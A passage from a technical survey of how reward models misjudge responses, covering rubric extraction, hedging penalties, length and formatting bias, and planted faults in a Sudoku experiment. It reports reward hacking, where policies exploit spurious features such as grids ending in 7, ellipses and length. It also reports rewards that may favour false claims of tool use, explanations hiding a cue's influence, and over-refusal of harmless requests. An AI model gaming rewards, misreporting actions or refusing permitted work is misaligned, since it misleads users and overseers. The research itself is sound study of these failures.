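where $P_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's probability that $y_1$ is the better response and $P_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's. If the reward model gives 0.9 and the judge gives 0.6, the pair adds $0.9\log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1\log(0.1/0.4) \approx 0.23$. If both give 0.9, it adds nothing.

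The search uses reinforcement learning. A language model writes candidate rubrics, and the fixed judge applies each one to a set of response pairs. The rubric's score is how closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's. At each step, the researchers also rewrite the language model's instructions to include what worked and failed in earlier attempts.

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models for chat. One was trained on data from Population A, a general group similar to ChatGPT users, and the other on data from Population B, experts who knew more about OpenAI's policies. The two groups also saw different prompts and responses, so the raters alone don't account for the differences between the rubrics.

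In a top-scoring rubric for Population A, the first criterion is addressing the request directly. The second is producing something usable, such as code, a list or a set of steps, which is described as "Highly valued even if minor inaccuracies." Accuracy is fourth. The rubric also rewards a confident tone and accepting the user's premise, and penalises caution when the user has invited a guess.

Under Population B's rubric, accuracy comes second and responses should avoid "overclaiming actions". The rubric tolerates a metaphor such as "pinned", but it counts claiming "email sent" when no email went out as "fake tool use", which is a fault. An early rubric for the same reward model capped the overall score at 3 for a false claim like "I just checked latest data", but not for an offer to look something up. Later rubrics mostly dropped such caps and matched the reward model better on new pairs.

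The published excerpts from Population A's rubric contain no similar penalty for false claims, though the reward model might still penalise them. A reward model that favours confidence and concrete results would probably score the false claim "I've sent the email" above "I can't send email from here", unless its raters noticed and objected.

Population A's rubric is also some evidence that reward models don't generally favour unfinished answers. It penalises abstract explanations with no deliverable, and responses that lack the structure or number of examples the user asked for. Under these criteria, a response that promised five ideas and then stopped would score badly, but one that gave all five could score well even if it contained a mistake.

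ARGO's criteria only approximate the reward model. A judge using the rubrics for Population A agreed with the reward model on about 76% of held-out pairs. Sodhi and colleagues also note that a single rubric can be too coarse for a domain as varied as chat. And a phrase in a rubric doesn't show how large an inaccuracy the reward model will fail to penalize, or how often.

The same paper, by Sodhi and colleagues, also examines a reward model for web pages, trained on human raters' choices between pages with the same content but different visual designs. In the paper's example, the model gave a higher score to the page with the stronger layout, even though some of that page's buttons were broken. The rubric that ARGO extracted put the most weight on content, layout and typography, and less on usability and whether the page worked.

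The reward model's judgment largely reflects what the raters wanted, since they were comparing appearance, and a broken button looks the same as a working one until somebody clicks it. As with the near-empty summaries that a faithfulness classifier approved, the problem arises when a developer uses a reward for one quality as if it covered the whole task. Sodhi and colleagues suggest adding a separate reward model or test for whether the page works.

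### Fluent text on another subject

A response can also be fluent, complete and about something else. A reward model could only score such text highly if its reward depended too little on the prompt. Researchers can test this by leaving the response alone, changing the prompt and scoring the pair again:

- Remove the prompt. If the reward barely changes, most of it came from the response alone.
- Shorten the prompt. Dropping "in five sentences" from a request for a story, for example, shows whether that instruction affected the reward.
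- Swap in a prompt from elsewhere. The response is now off-subject, and its reward should fall.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, ran tests of this kind in mathematics. They used four reward models trained on solutions marked correct or incorrect rather than on human preferences. For each solution, they removed the question, swapped it for another, or replaced its numbers with random ones. They also removed parts of the solution.

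Removing the question changed the rewards least, swapping it for another changed them more, and changing its numbers changed them most, especially on GSM8K. Xu and colleagues conclude that the rewards depend mostly on whether a solution is internally consistent, and that the importance of understanding the question has been overstated.

The results for altered numbers suggest a different interpretation. A reward model can react to a changed number in the question only if it compares the question with the solution in some way. Removing the question leaves nothing for the solution to contradict, and a worked solution usually repeats the important numbers and names what it is calculating. A person could mark much of the solution without seeing the question, but would still object if given the wrong question.

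Best-of-n results show how much this matters in practice. Xu and colleagues measured the percentage of correct picks across four mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward model | Solutions per problem | No reward model | Original question | Question removed | Question swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM 1.5B | 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM 7B | 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
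| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B-PRM | 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

(The two Llama models were choosing among solutions from a much weaker policy, so their figures are lower throughout.)

All four reward models keep most of their benefit when the question is removed. When they are given the wrong question, the two Llama models do slightly worse than using no reward model, and the larger Skywork model's benefit nearly disappears. The smallest model keeps about half of its benefit, which suggests that it ranks solutions partly by features unrelated to the question. But its benefit with the right question is only 2.1 points, and small differences here may be noise, since on one benchmark it picked slightly better solutions after the question was removed.

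These tests don't directly show whether an off-topic response can outscore an on-topic one. When Xu and colleagues swap the question, every solution in the group becomes off-topic, so the reward model scores only equally irrelevant responses. They also report the size of each change in reward but not its direction. A more direct test would mix a good solution to a different problem into a group of honest attempts and count how often it scored highest. Developers can build training pairs the same way, using responses to other prompts as the rejected ones.

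RewardBench 2 comes closer with a category called Focus, which tests whether a reward model, given a general request, prefers good on-topic answers. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) reports Focus scores for ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models of several sizes. The 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 16.4 out of 100, the 8-billion one 75.6 and the 32-billion one 91.1. All three were built on Qwen3 and trained on the same preference data. Off-topic text therefore looks like a serious problem for very small reward models and a limited one for larger ones, at least on ordinary text that does not come from a policy optimised against the reward model.

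Making a reward depend more on its input can also go wrong. *CRoS* (2026) examines rewards meant to encourage reasoning that supports the final answer, computed by removing steps from a model's reasoning and measuring the effect on that answer. Models trained on these rewards wrote shorter, less informative reasoning that often never derived the answer. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, found short additions to the prompt that raised the rewards models gave their own answers without improving the answers.

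### When the bare answer scores highest

Nikulkov also gives an example in which a reward model prefers the answer with nothing around it. The prompt is "What is the capital of Italy?" and the reward model, built on Qwen3-32B, scored five responses:

- "Rome" received the highest reward.
- "It is Rome" scored lower. The score dropped at the opening words, then rose sharply when "Rome" appeared.
- "Rome, also known as The Eternal City" also scored lower. The score fell as the extra phrase began and partly recovered once the phrase turned out to be true.
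- "Rome, GA", which names a city in the American state of Georgia, lost reward because of its ending.
- "Rome, also known as The City of Love" lost reward because of the false nickname.

It is possible to follow the score word by word because of how Nikulkov trained the model. An ordinary reward model's outputs before the last token are mostly noise. His method, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling, adds two terms to the Bradley–Terry loss. One pulls the output at every earlier token toward the final reward, and the other pulls it toward the output at the next token. The aim is for the output after the first $k$ tokens to equal the average final reward of responses that begin that way:

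$$r(x, y_{0..k}) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y) \mid x, y_{0..k}\big]$$

The method achieves this only approximately, but the improvement is large. Given only the first half of each response, the 32B model picked the preferred one 88.9% of the time, compared with 60.1% for an ordinary reward model of the same size. The new training barely changed how well the final rewards ranked complete responses (93.6% and 93.5%).

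Nikulkov shows similar behaviour on a request for the first ten Fibonacci numbers. The score drops sharply when a response gives 10 instead of 8, and it also drops when a response continues to an eleventh number.

The Rome example shows that a reward model trained on ordinary preference pairs doesn't necessarily favour padding. But it covers only one easy question and one reward model, and adding filler such as "Thank you. No problem!" raises the reward with some other reward models. A model with 32 billion parameters has very likely learned the capital of Italy, so it can identify "Rome" as a complete answer. On a question it can't answer, its score might depend more on how thorough a response looks.

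All five responses also contain the word "Rome", so the comparison shows how much filler around an answer lowers the score, not how the model scores filler alone. The low score after "It is" doesn't show that either, because the model is estimating the reward of responses that continue from there, and most of them would presumably name a city. Nikulkov notes that the score often jumps at the token that ends a response, because until then the text could still improve or get worse. To find out how the model scores a response that announces an answer but never gives it, someone would have to end the response at "It is" and read the reward there.

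## Useful answers that reward models score too low

Reward models also make the opposite error and give low scores to answers that people find useful. This error is harder to notice because a policy trained away from an answer such as "I don't know" stops writing it, while an overrated phrase such as "Thought Process:" appears throughout the policy's output. Most of the evidence therefore comes from researchers who wrote or collected useful answers and scored them directly.

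### A requested "I don't know"

In 2024, two researchers looked inside a reward model to find what raised and lowered its scores. The model is small and old by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters. It is based on the language model GPT-J and was trained on Anthropic's public dataset of about 160,000 preference pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a hidden state $h$ as a sum of a few components called features:

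$$h \approx c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the fixed direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is how active that feature is. On any given text, $f_i$ is zero for nearly all features. Ideally each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as a phrase. To switch a feature off, the researchers subtracted $f_i d_i$ from the hidden state and ran the rest of the network to get a new reward. A higher reward meant that the feature had been lowering it.

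They trained autoencoders with 32,000 features each on six layers and studied the 2,000 pairs with the largest reward gaps. To save time, they estimated each feature's effect from the slope of the reward, then switched off only the 300 features with the largest estimates, one at a time.

One feature responded to "I don't know". Switching it off raised the reward of a human-preferred response from 4.79 to 6.02. The phrase had therefore lowered its reward by more than the average gap between preferred and rejected responses in the dataset, which was 1.04.

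The researchers then wrote a prompt to which "I don't know" was the intended reply. That reply scored −7.19, below the irrelevant "Paris is the capital of France." and a "yo mama" joke. Switching off the feature raised the score but did not close the gap. Punctuation explained some of the remaining gap, because versions of the reply with punctuation scored higher.

Other features penalised parts of web addresses, such as "https" and the slashes after ".com". A reply with made-up links scored below the same fact about Paris, and switching off the five strongest features didn't change that. This is weaker evidence of an error, since made-up links can be worse than a true but irrelevant fact. But the features responded to the address itself, and real links are often useful.

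The model also penalised exact repetition of earlier text. Across five questions, switching off two repetition features raised the scores of verbatim repeats the most, paraphrases a little and unrelated replies not at all. Such a penalty would have been useful in the training runs that produced looping text, but here it also lowered the score of a direct answer that the user had requested.

Plain correct answers scored lower than padded ones. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to "France's capital is Paris." raised its reward considerably. Conceding a mistake with "You're right" or "I stand corrected" also raised the reward considerably.

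A commenter objected that the model might score realistic replies sensibly and fail only on hand-written ones unlike its training data. One of the researchers replied that this was probably true of the pleasantries because, as far as he knew, the assistant in the dataset never phrased them that way. He blamed the other results partly on inconsistent labels and a small model that was poor at telling good replies from bad ones. He expected a reward model for ChatGPT to do better.

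The objection is weaker for "I don't know", because the researchers found that penalty on real pairs before writing any prompts. The commenter had also counted strings in the dataset and thought the counts, especially for web addresses, made it easy to see where the model's habits came from. Many individual pairs, however, did not fit the pattern.

### Hedged answers in newer reward models

The penalty on doubt has outlasted GPT-J. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and one from the Allen Institute for AI. They took questions with known answers from four benchmarks and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some of the answers. A good reward model, they argue, should rank the four combinations like this:

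$$r(\text{correct}) \ge r(\text{correct, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong})$$

All five models broke the last part of the ordering by scoring a direct wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. Their accuracy at picking the correct answer also fell by 22.6% on average when that answer contained the hedge.

The first inequality allows some penalty for hedging, because a needless hedge makes a correct answer less useful. But a penalty so large that a false answer scores higher than a true one is hard to justify on grounds of style.

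Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the penalty. They averaged the final hidden states of hedged answers, subtracted the average for direct ones, and scaled the difference to length 1 to get a direction $p$. Removing that direction from a hidden state gives $h - (p^\top h)\,p$. For a reward model with a linear output layer, the reward changes to

$$r' = r - (p^\top h)(w^\top p)$$

where $w$ holds the output layer's weights. If an answer has $p^\top h = 3$ and $w^\top p = -0.8$, hedging contributed −2.4 to its reward, and the correction gives those 2.4 points back.

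After the correction, the models scored direct wording higher on questions where they had ranked the plain answers correctly, and hedged wording higher where they had ranked those answers wrongly. The hidden states therefore carried some information about whether the model could answer the question, which the general penalty on hedging had been masking.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that human raters also penalise admissions of uncertainty and often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one. If so, a reward model that gives hedged answers low scores is correctly predicting the labels it was trained on. The paper does not measure how often raters do this.

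Developers can give labellers a different standard. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a rating rubric that gives a confident but entirely wrong answer 1 out of 5, an unconfident wrong answer 2, and "I don't know" 3. Training a reward model on labels that follow this rubric would push it to score "I don't know" above a confident wrong answer.

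### Short answers and long ones

Older reward models are known to favour long answers over brief ones. Fein and colleagues tested whether this is still true using grade-school maths problems. For each problem they had a correct solution (171 words on average), a wrong one of similar length (184 words), and a wordier version of the correct one (477 words). They then compared how often each reward model preferred the short correct solution to the wrong one with how often it preferred the long correct solution to the wrong one.

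The oldest of the five, a DeBERTa model from 2023, usually picked the correct solution when it was long but did no better than chance when it was short. Several of the newer models had the reverse problem and sometimes preferred a concise wrong solution to a wordy correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think they overcorrected.

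By contrast, most of the six models tested in *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025), including two Skywork reward models, favoured verbose replies. The test used pairs of replies to questions about values, such as whether family is important, and varied style separately from content. Gemini-2.5-Flash favoured concise replies, while GPT-4.1-Mini also favoured confident wording.

Both results can be right. Extra words in a maths solution mostly repeat what the reader already has, but in a reply about family they may add considerations. Whether a reward model underrates brief answers depends on the task as well as the model, so opposite errors on different tasks could nearly cancel out in a single measure of length bias across all prompts.

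### Requests that need no refusal

A reward model can also favour refusing a harmless request over answering it. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to imagine having a particular motive for each borderline request and rate responses to it. When the request was for classic jokes, the benign motive was to compile a light-hearted book, and the malicious one was to rework the jokes to offend people.

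The responses were flat refusals ("I can't answer that"), refusals with a reason, refusals with an offer of something related, partial compliance, and full answers. The researchers use "partial compliance" to mean general information with no actionable detail and no explicit refusal. Participants liked full answers best and partial compliance second. Partial compliance cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The six reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested scored partial compliance too low, and they often reinforced the flat or explained refusals that language models already tend to give.

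These ratings are an imperfect standard for a reward model. Participants also preferred full answers when they imagined a malicious motive, and a developer has good reason to overrule that preference. The request reads the same whether the motive is benign or malicious, so a reward model given only the request and the response has to give the response the same score in either case. Suppose an answer is worth +1 when the user is benign and −5 when the user is malicious, and a refusal is worth 0. Answering is then better only if more than five in six users are benign. A low score for compliance could reflect a lower estimate of that share, or a higher estimate of the harm, rather than a failure to detect that the answer is useful.

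Partial compliance is also deliberately vague, so a reward model that has learned to penalise answers for promising content they don't deliver may penalise partial compliance for the same reason.

Harmless requests make a cleaner test because refusing them has no benefit. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) trains a policy on such requests by averaging a helpfulness reward from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B with a reward from GPT-5-mini, which checks for refusals. The separate check suggests that the researchers did not trust the reward model alone to discourage refusals, but this design does not measure how the reward model scores refusals.

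### Explanations that admit an influence

Another kind of useful answer reveals a flaw in how the model reached it. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours option B. They kept the cases where the cue changed a model's answer, usually from right to wrong. Some explanations mentioned the cue's influence, while others justified the new answer without mentioning the cue.

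For each question, the researchers sampled ten more responses, looking for one explanation that admitted the cue and one that hid it, both with the same final answer. They then told GPT-4o to rate each explanation separately from 0 to 10 and to favour responses that follow the user's instructions. They used GPT-4o as a judge model in place of reward models they could not access.

Excluding ties, GPT-4o gave the higher rating to the explanation that hid the cue in 63% of cases for Gemini's reasoning model and 71% for Qwen's. In one example, the question was which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders, and both explanations gave the wrong answer, Hohokam. The explanation that cited the need to respect the professor's choice scored 0, and the one that only asserted that the Hohokam built temple mounds scored 9.

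The exact rates are uncertain. The paper's breakdown by cue gives 65% to 86% for Gemini and 84% to 100% for Qwen, all above the overall figures, so the overall figures may include other cues or count cases differently. Many of the breakdown's margins of error are close to 20 points. Some prompts told the model not to be swayed by the cue, which would justify giving a lower rating to a response that admitted being swayed. But the preference also appeared with the professor cue, where the prompt had no such instruction.

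Length could account for some of the effect. When Chua and Evans replaced GPT-4o's ratings with a rule that the shorter explanation wins, the explanation that hid the cue won 69% of the time for Gemini and 82% for Qwen. Admitting the cue's influence takes extra words, so any penalty on length would discourage admitting it.

GPT-4o's ratings are also understandable. An explanation that does its own analysis and then defers to a professor reads like poor reasoning, and GPT-4o's input did not show that the cleaner explanation came from a model swayed by the same professor. A person who knew this would probably value the admission of deference, because it gives a reason not to trust the answer. A rater comparing only the texts might well choose as GPT-4o did, and a reward model trained on those choices would learn the same preference.

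### Good answers from an unfamiliar source

A reward model can also underrate good answers because they come from a kind of writer missing from its training data. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a 220-million-parameter model on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, to give higher scores to answers with more upvotes. It gave low scores to ChatGPT's answers, although the researchers' annotators preferred them to the top-voted human answers by 57% to 43%.

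Rosset and colleagues then added other kinds of training pairs, each built so that one answer was better in a known way. In one test, they mixed the human answers to a question with about 40 answers to related questions and checked how high the model ranked the top-voted answer (always ranking it first would score 100, and always second would score 50). In the other, they used pairs of answers by language models to 500 difficult research questions and measured how often the model agreed with the majority of annotators.

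| Training pairs | Rank of top-voted answer | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Upvotes only | 31.2 | 38.3% |
| Plus answers to related questions as the worse option | 64.3 | 34.2% |
| Plus ChatGPT answers with and without sources | 65.5 | 56.5% |
| All types of pairs | 64.6 | 66.8% |

The upvote model's 38.3% accuracy is worse than guessing, so it systematically gave higher scores to the answers that annotators rejected. Annotators chose GPT-4's answer over ChatGPT's 94% of the time, but the upvote model agreed with them on only 28% of those pairs. Whatever lowered its scores for ChatGPT's writing was presumably even stronger in GPT-4's.

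The second row shows that teaching a reward model to reject bad answers does not necessarily teach it to recognise good ones of an unfamiliar kind. Training on answers to other questions taught the model to reject off-topic text, and the first measure doubled. But agreement with annotators fell slightly, and it rose above chance only after the model had trained on pairs written by ChatGPT.

### A wrong score, a wrong label or a different taste

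When a reward model disagrees with the human label on a pair of responses, the label may be wrong. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined this with the same Anthropic dataset that was used to train the GPT-J model. The study compared a small OpenAssistant reward model before and after training on that dataset. Training raised the model's agreement with the human labels from 57% of pairs to 74%, so the trained model still disagreed with the label on 26% of pairs.

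As a second opinion, they had GPT-4 Turbo label whether each response was helpful and whether it was harmless, then derived a preference from those labels.

| Reward model's ranking before and after training | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label |
|---|---|---|
| With the human label both times | 48% | 86% |
| Against it, then with it | 26% | 74% |
| Against it both times | 18% | 34% |
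| With it, then against it | 8% | 47% |

GPT-4 Turbo detected no difference between the responses in 73% of all pairs, so the last column covers only the remaining pairs. Where the reward model disagreed with the label both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo usually disagreed with it too. Revel and colleagues also read pairs themselves and often could not tell the two responses apart. These findings support the reply about inconsistent labels in the GPT-J study, and they mean the 26% is not a count of the reward model's errors.

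But two models can share a mistake. Both were trained on large amounts of text and may have picked up the same preference for polished writing. Revel and colleagues also warn that different labelling models can disagree. More human judgements would be better evidence. If most new raters reverse the original label, it was probably wrong, and if most confirm it, the reward model is probably wrong.

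Even a perfect reward model would disagree with some human labels, because labellers disagree with each other. In Stiennon and colleagues' news summaries, two labellers agreed 66.9% of the time. If each labeller picks the majority's choice with probability $q$, two labellers agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which equals 0.669 when $q$ is about 0.79. A reward model that always predicted the majority's choice would seem wrong on about 21% of individual labels.

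Researchers can avoid relying on raters' labels by using questions with checkable answers. If a reward model scores a hedged correct answer below a wrong one, it has made an error whatever the raters said. Researchers can also change only the wording of a response. Revel and colleagues had a language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone with the same meaning, and agreement with the labels fell from 74% to 71%. The labels were no worse than before, although people might also have judged some of the rewritten responses differently.

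Adding more raters will not settle differences in taste, so these need another test. If 60% of people prefer a brief answer and 40% a detailed one, the Bradley–Terry model learns a reward gap of $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ in favour of brevity. This correctly predicts the group's preferences but ranks the answers wrongly for the 40% who prefer detail. Asking the same raters again would help separate taste from carelessness, since a person with a real preference should repeat it. Comparing groups also helps. For example, the reward models for general users and policy experts yielded different rubrics under ARGO.

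Ghate and colleagues instead told each model what an imagined user preferred and checked whether it chose accordingly. The best models were right more than 99% of the time when the description contained only the relevant preferences, but at most about 75% of the time when it also included roughly 200 statements about the user's other values. The first figure is inflated because the researchers had kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 succeeded under the same conditions. Still, if a brief answer scores low until the prompt says that the user likes brevity, and then scores high, the low score probably reflected an assumption about the user's taste.

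## Where the errors come from, and what fixing each cause shows

Looping text can score well because labellers approved of it, because it shares some property with good answers, or because the reward model never trained on anything like it. The reward alone doesn't show which cause is responsible, and each needs a different fix. In 2022, Pang and colleagues separated the causes by introducing them one at a time in a small task with known correct answers.

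### Three faults planted in a Sudoku task

A completed Sudoku grid has 81 cells, each holding a digit from 1 to 9. It is valid if no digit repeats within a row, a column or one of the nine 3-by-3 boxes. Pang and colleagues wrote grids row by row as sequences of digits, gave a small language model the first 36 to 80 digits, and had it supply the rest. A classifier trained on grids labelled valid or invalid provided the reward by estimating the probability that a grid was valid. Since a simple program can check any grid, the researchers could compare the reward with each grid's actual validity throughout training.

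They ran the experiment with three different faults in the classifier's training data.

| Planted fault | Classifier's accuracy on held-out grids | What it got wrong | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled grids | 99.3% | Accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 | Reward above 0.8, under 15% of grids valid |
| Spurious feature | 99.9% | Gave an average of 0.983 to invalid grids whose last nine digits don't repeat | About 7% of grids valid in the first 1,500 steps |
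| Coverage gap | 96.5% | Accepted 659 of 1,000 invalid grids with an unfamiliar last digit | Reward above 0.8, under 10% of grids valid |

### Mislabelled responses

The training set for the experiment on labelling errors had a million grids, half of them labelled valid. Of those, 500 (0.05% of the whole set) were actually invalid. These 500 were the only grids in the set that ended in 7, so every grid ending in 7 was labelled valid, and the classifier learned to accept them all.

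During reinforcement learning, the share of the language model's grids ending in 7 rose to about 85%, compared with 0.1% of the correct completions. Another model, trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid (including the 500 wrong ones), got 74.7% of its grids right. The wrong labels did little harm until a policy was optimized for high rewards.

The 99.3% accuracy couldn't have revealed the problem. The test grids came from the same data, so only about one in 2,000 ended in 7, and those grids had the same wrong label. When the classifier accepted one, the test counted it as correct.

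Errors in real preference data are rarely this uniform. Pang and colleagues wanted to imitate systematic mistakes, such as labellers misjudging a whole group of sentences on a rare topic. Random mistakes matter less. Suppose labellers pick the wrong response at random in 10% of comparisons. A response that should win 80% of comparisons then wins $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$ of them, so a reward model trained on these labels will still give it the higher reward.

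A small number of systematically biased pairs can also affect a reward model for chat. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, started from UltraFeedback, a public set of responses that GPT-4 had graded, and deleted every pair that contained bold text or a list. They then added pairs in which the two responses were identical except that the preferred one had the formatting. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 such pairs for each format and counted how often the formatted version scored higher. A neutral model would prefer it about half the time.

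Without any added pairs, the version with a list won 51.0% of the time. When added pairs favouring lists made up 0.7% of the data, it won 77.5% of the time. The same share of pairs favouring bold text raised the bold version's win rate from 57.5% to 88.0%. The list results also show that removing the added pairs, fewer than 1% of the total, makes the reward model almost neutral about lists again.

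The 57.5% for bold text is harder to explain, because the data behind it contained no bold text. With 200 pairs, it is only about two standard errors above 50%, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, the preference must come from something other than the formatting of the preference pairs.

These win rates show the direction of a preference but not its size. A reward model that added 0.01 points for bold text would choose the bold version every time two responses were otherwise identical, but the bonus would rarely matter when the responses differed in substance. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found cases where bold text led GPT-4, acting as a judge, to prefer the response with worse content, so the effect is sometimes large enough to matter, at least for that judge.

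### Spurious features in correctly labelled data

A reward model can learn to rely on a spurious feature even if every label is correct. In the Sudoku experiment, the training set had 200,000 valid grids and 200,000 invalid ones, all correctly labelled. But 99.9% of the invalid grids had a repeated digit among their last nine, and no valid grid did. Random digits would produce about the same rate, since nine of them are all different only $9!/9^9 \approx 0.09\%$ of the time. A classifier that only checked the last nine digits for repeats would have been right on about 99.95% of the grids.

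The language model learned to avoid repeats in that stretch. In the first 1,500 training steps, it wrote 133,283 completions without such a repeat, and 92.8% of them were invalid. The invalid ones received an average reward of 0.983 and the valid ones 0.999, so the model had very little to gain from making its grids valid.

One repair is to train on invalid grids that are harder to spot. For the coverage experiment, Pang and colleagues made invalid grids by swapping digits in valid ones 1 to 20 times. Checking only the last nine digits for repeats would miss some of these. A classifier trained on them accepted only one in 1,000 invalid grids of the same kind. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but the result suggests that a classifier learns the real rule better from near-misses than from random digits.

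Pang and colleagues found the same problem in real Chinese-to-English translation data. Expert annotators had marked up to five errors in each translation, and a classifier learned to predict which words were free of errors. The reward for a translation was the sum of the classifier's scores for its tokens. In the annotated translations, 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") were error-free, probably because translators mostly used them where the source required them. The classifier scored ellipses close to 1 wherever they appeared. During reinforcement learning, the share of translations with an ellipsis rose to more than three quarters.

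The reward rose, but the translations didn't get better. The policy's score on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a reference translation, was 23.1 before this training and never exceeded 21.0 afterwards, despite a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1.

When the researchers retrained the classifier and translator, the translator overused different words. In one run it overused "conduct", which makes up only 0.01% of the tokens in the data but is error-free about 95% of the time. It wrote that 66 countries "have been able to conduct the evidence in the dissemination of the virus". In another run it overused "in accordance with". Pang and colleagues suspect that blocking particular words would just lead the translator to use others, perhaps harder to notice. The runs support this, since the overused phrase changed each time without anyone blocking the earlier ones.

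### Length in early chat reward models

Length is the best-known spurious feature in chat. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues studied it in *A Long Way To Go* (2023), using reward models built on LLaMA-7B, a small language model by current standards. They used three public datasets: WebGPT, which has human comparisons of long answers to questions; Stack Exchange answers ranked by upvotes; and RLCD, a set of conversations with preferences generated by a language model.

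They also tried changing the training data. "Balancing" removes pairs until, for any given difference in length, the longer response is preferred as often as the shorter one. "Random pairing" adds pairs in which a rejected response to the right prompt is labeled better than a preferred response to some other prompt. The table gives the correlation between length and reward within sets of eight sampled responses, with the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs in brackets.

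| Training data | Pairs in which the longer response won | Standard training | Balancing | Random pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 (61.5%) | −0.13 (52.6%) | 0.35 (62.5%) |
| Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 0.55 (70.0%) | −0.09 (61.9%) | 0.37 (72.6%) |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 (80.0%) | 0.62 (73.1%) | 0.43 (80.0%) |

The labels favour long responses only slightly, and the dataset with the weakest tilt produced the strongest correlation between length and reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 55.7% win rate for longer responses corresponds to a reward gap of only $\log(0.557/0.443) \approx 0.23$. To find out why the correlation was so strong, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward gap on every training pair. On most pairs the gap stayed close to zero, so the model hadn't learned to tell the responses apart. Where the model was confident, it was usually right when people had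 preferred the longer response and wrong when they had preferred the shorter one. Length is easy to detect and was slightly useful for predicting the labels, so the models relied on it when they hadn't learned the other features people preferred.

Balancing tests this explanation. On WebGPT it removed the correlation, but accuracy fell almost to chance, which suggests that the reward model had learned little besides length. Some of that loss may come from having fewer pairs to train on after balancing. On RLCD the correlation hardly changed, so an imbalance between long and short winners can't be the main cause there.

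Random pairing weakened the correlation on all three datasets without reducing accuracy. An irrelevant response can be long and well written, so the reward model has to use the prompt to reject it.

Singhal and colleagues also trained policies without a reward model, rewarding them instead for getting close to a target length. A panel of simulated annotators built from language models preferred these policies' answers to those from ordinary training in 43% to 48% of comparisons, so length alone reproduced most of the apparent benefit of the reward models. The panel may favour long answers, but longer answers to these questions can also be more informative, so the result doesn't show that the improvement was entirely spurious.

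### Separating length from quality

Deleting data is a wasteful way to correct for length, because many of the deleted pairs also contain information about quality. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, kept all the data and changed the reward model. Their model has two output layers reading the same hidden state. One gives a quality reward $r^Q$ and the other a length reward $r^L$, and the usual Bradley–Terry loss applies to their sum. Two more terms push length into the second output:

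$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(r^Q + r^L) + \lambda_L\Big(\big|\rho(r^Q, \ell)\big| - \rho(r^L, \ell)\Big) + \lambda_O\,\big|w_Q^\top w_L\big|$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of tokens in a response, $\rho$ is the correlation over a training batch, and $w_Q$ and $w_L$ are the weights of the two output layers. The middle term is smallest when the quality reward is uncorrelated with length and the length reward is perfectly correlated with it. The last term discourages the two layers from reading the same direction in the hidden state. Both $\lambda$ values were 1. After training, the developer discards $r^L$ and uses $r^Q$ as the reward.

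The researchers trained this model on conversations from OpenAssistant, a public dataset written and ranked by volunteers. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.451 to −0.03, while accuracy on held-out pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Length had therefore not been essential to most of the model's correct choices. Eight college students compared policies trained on the quality reward with policies trained with a simple length penalty, at similar average lengths, and preferred those trained on the quality reward.

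But a correlation near zero doesn't mean that the preference for long responses has gone. The longer response had won 66% of the test pairs, and the accuracy on the two kinds of pair still differed widely:

| Test pairs | Ordinary reward model | Quality reward from ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response preferred | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Shorter response preferred | 39.3% | 45.4% |

When people preferred the shorter response, ODIN still chose wrongly more than half the time. This may be partly because the correlation between quality reward and length is computed over a whole batch of responses to different prompts. If the quality reward were lower on prompts that need long answers, it could still rise with length among responses to the same prompt. Pairs with a shorter winner may also be harder to judge, for example because the shorter response wins on a subtle point of accuracy.

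ODIN also works only if the property to be removed is known in advance and easy to count. *ODIN* leaves other kinds of overoptimisation to future work.

### Bold text, lists and emojis

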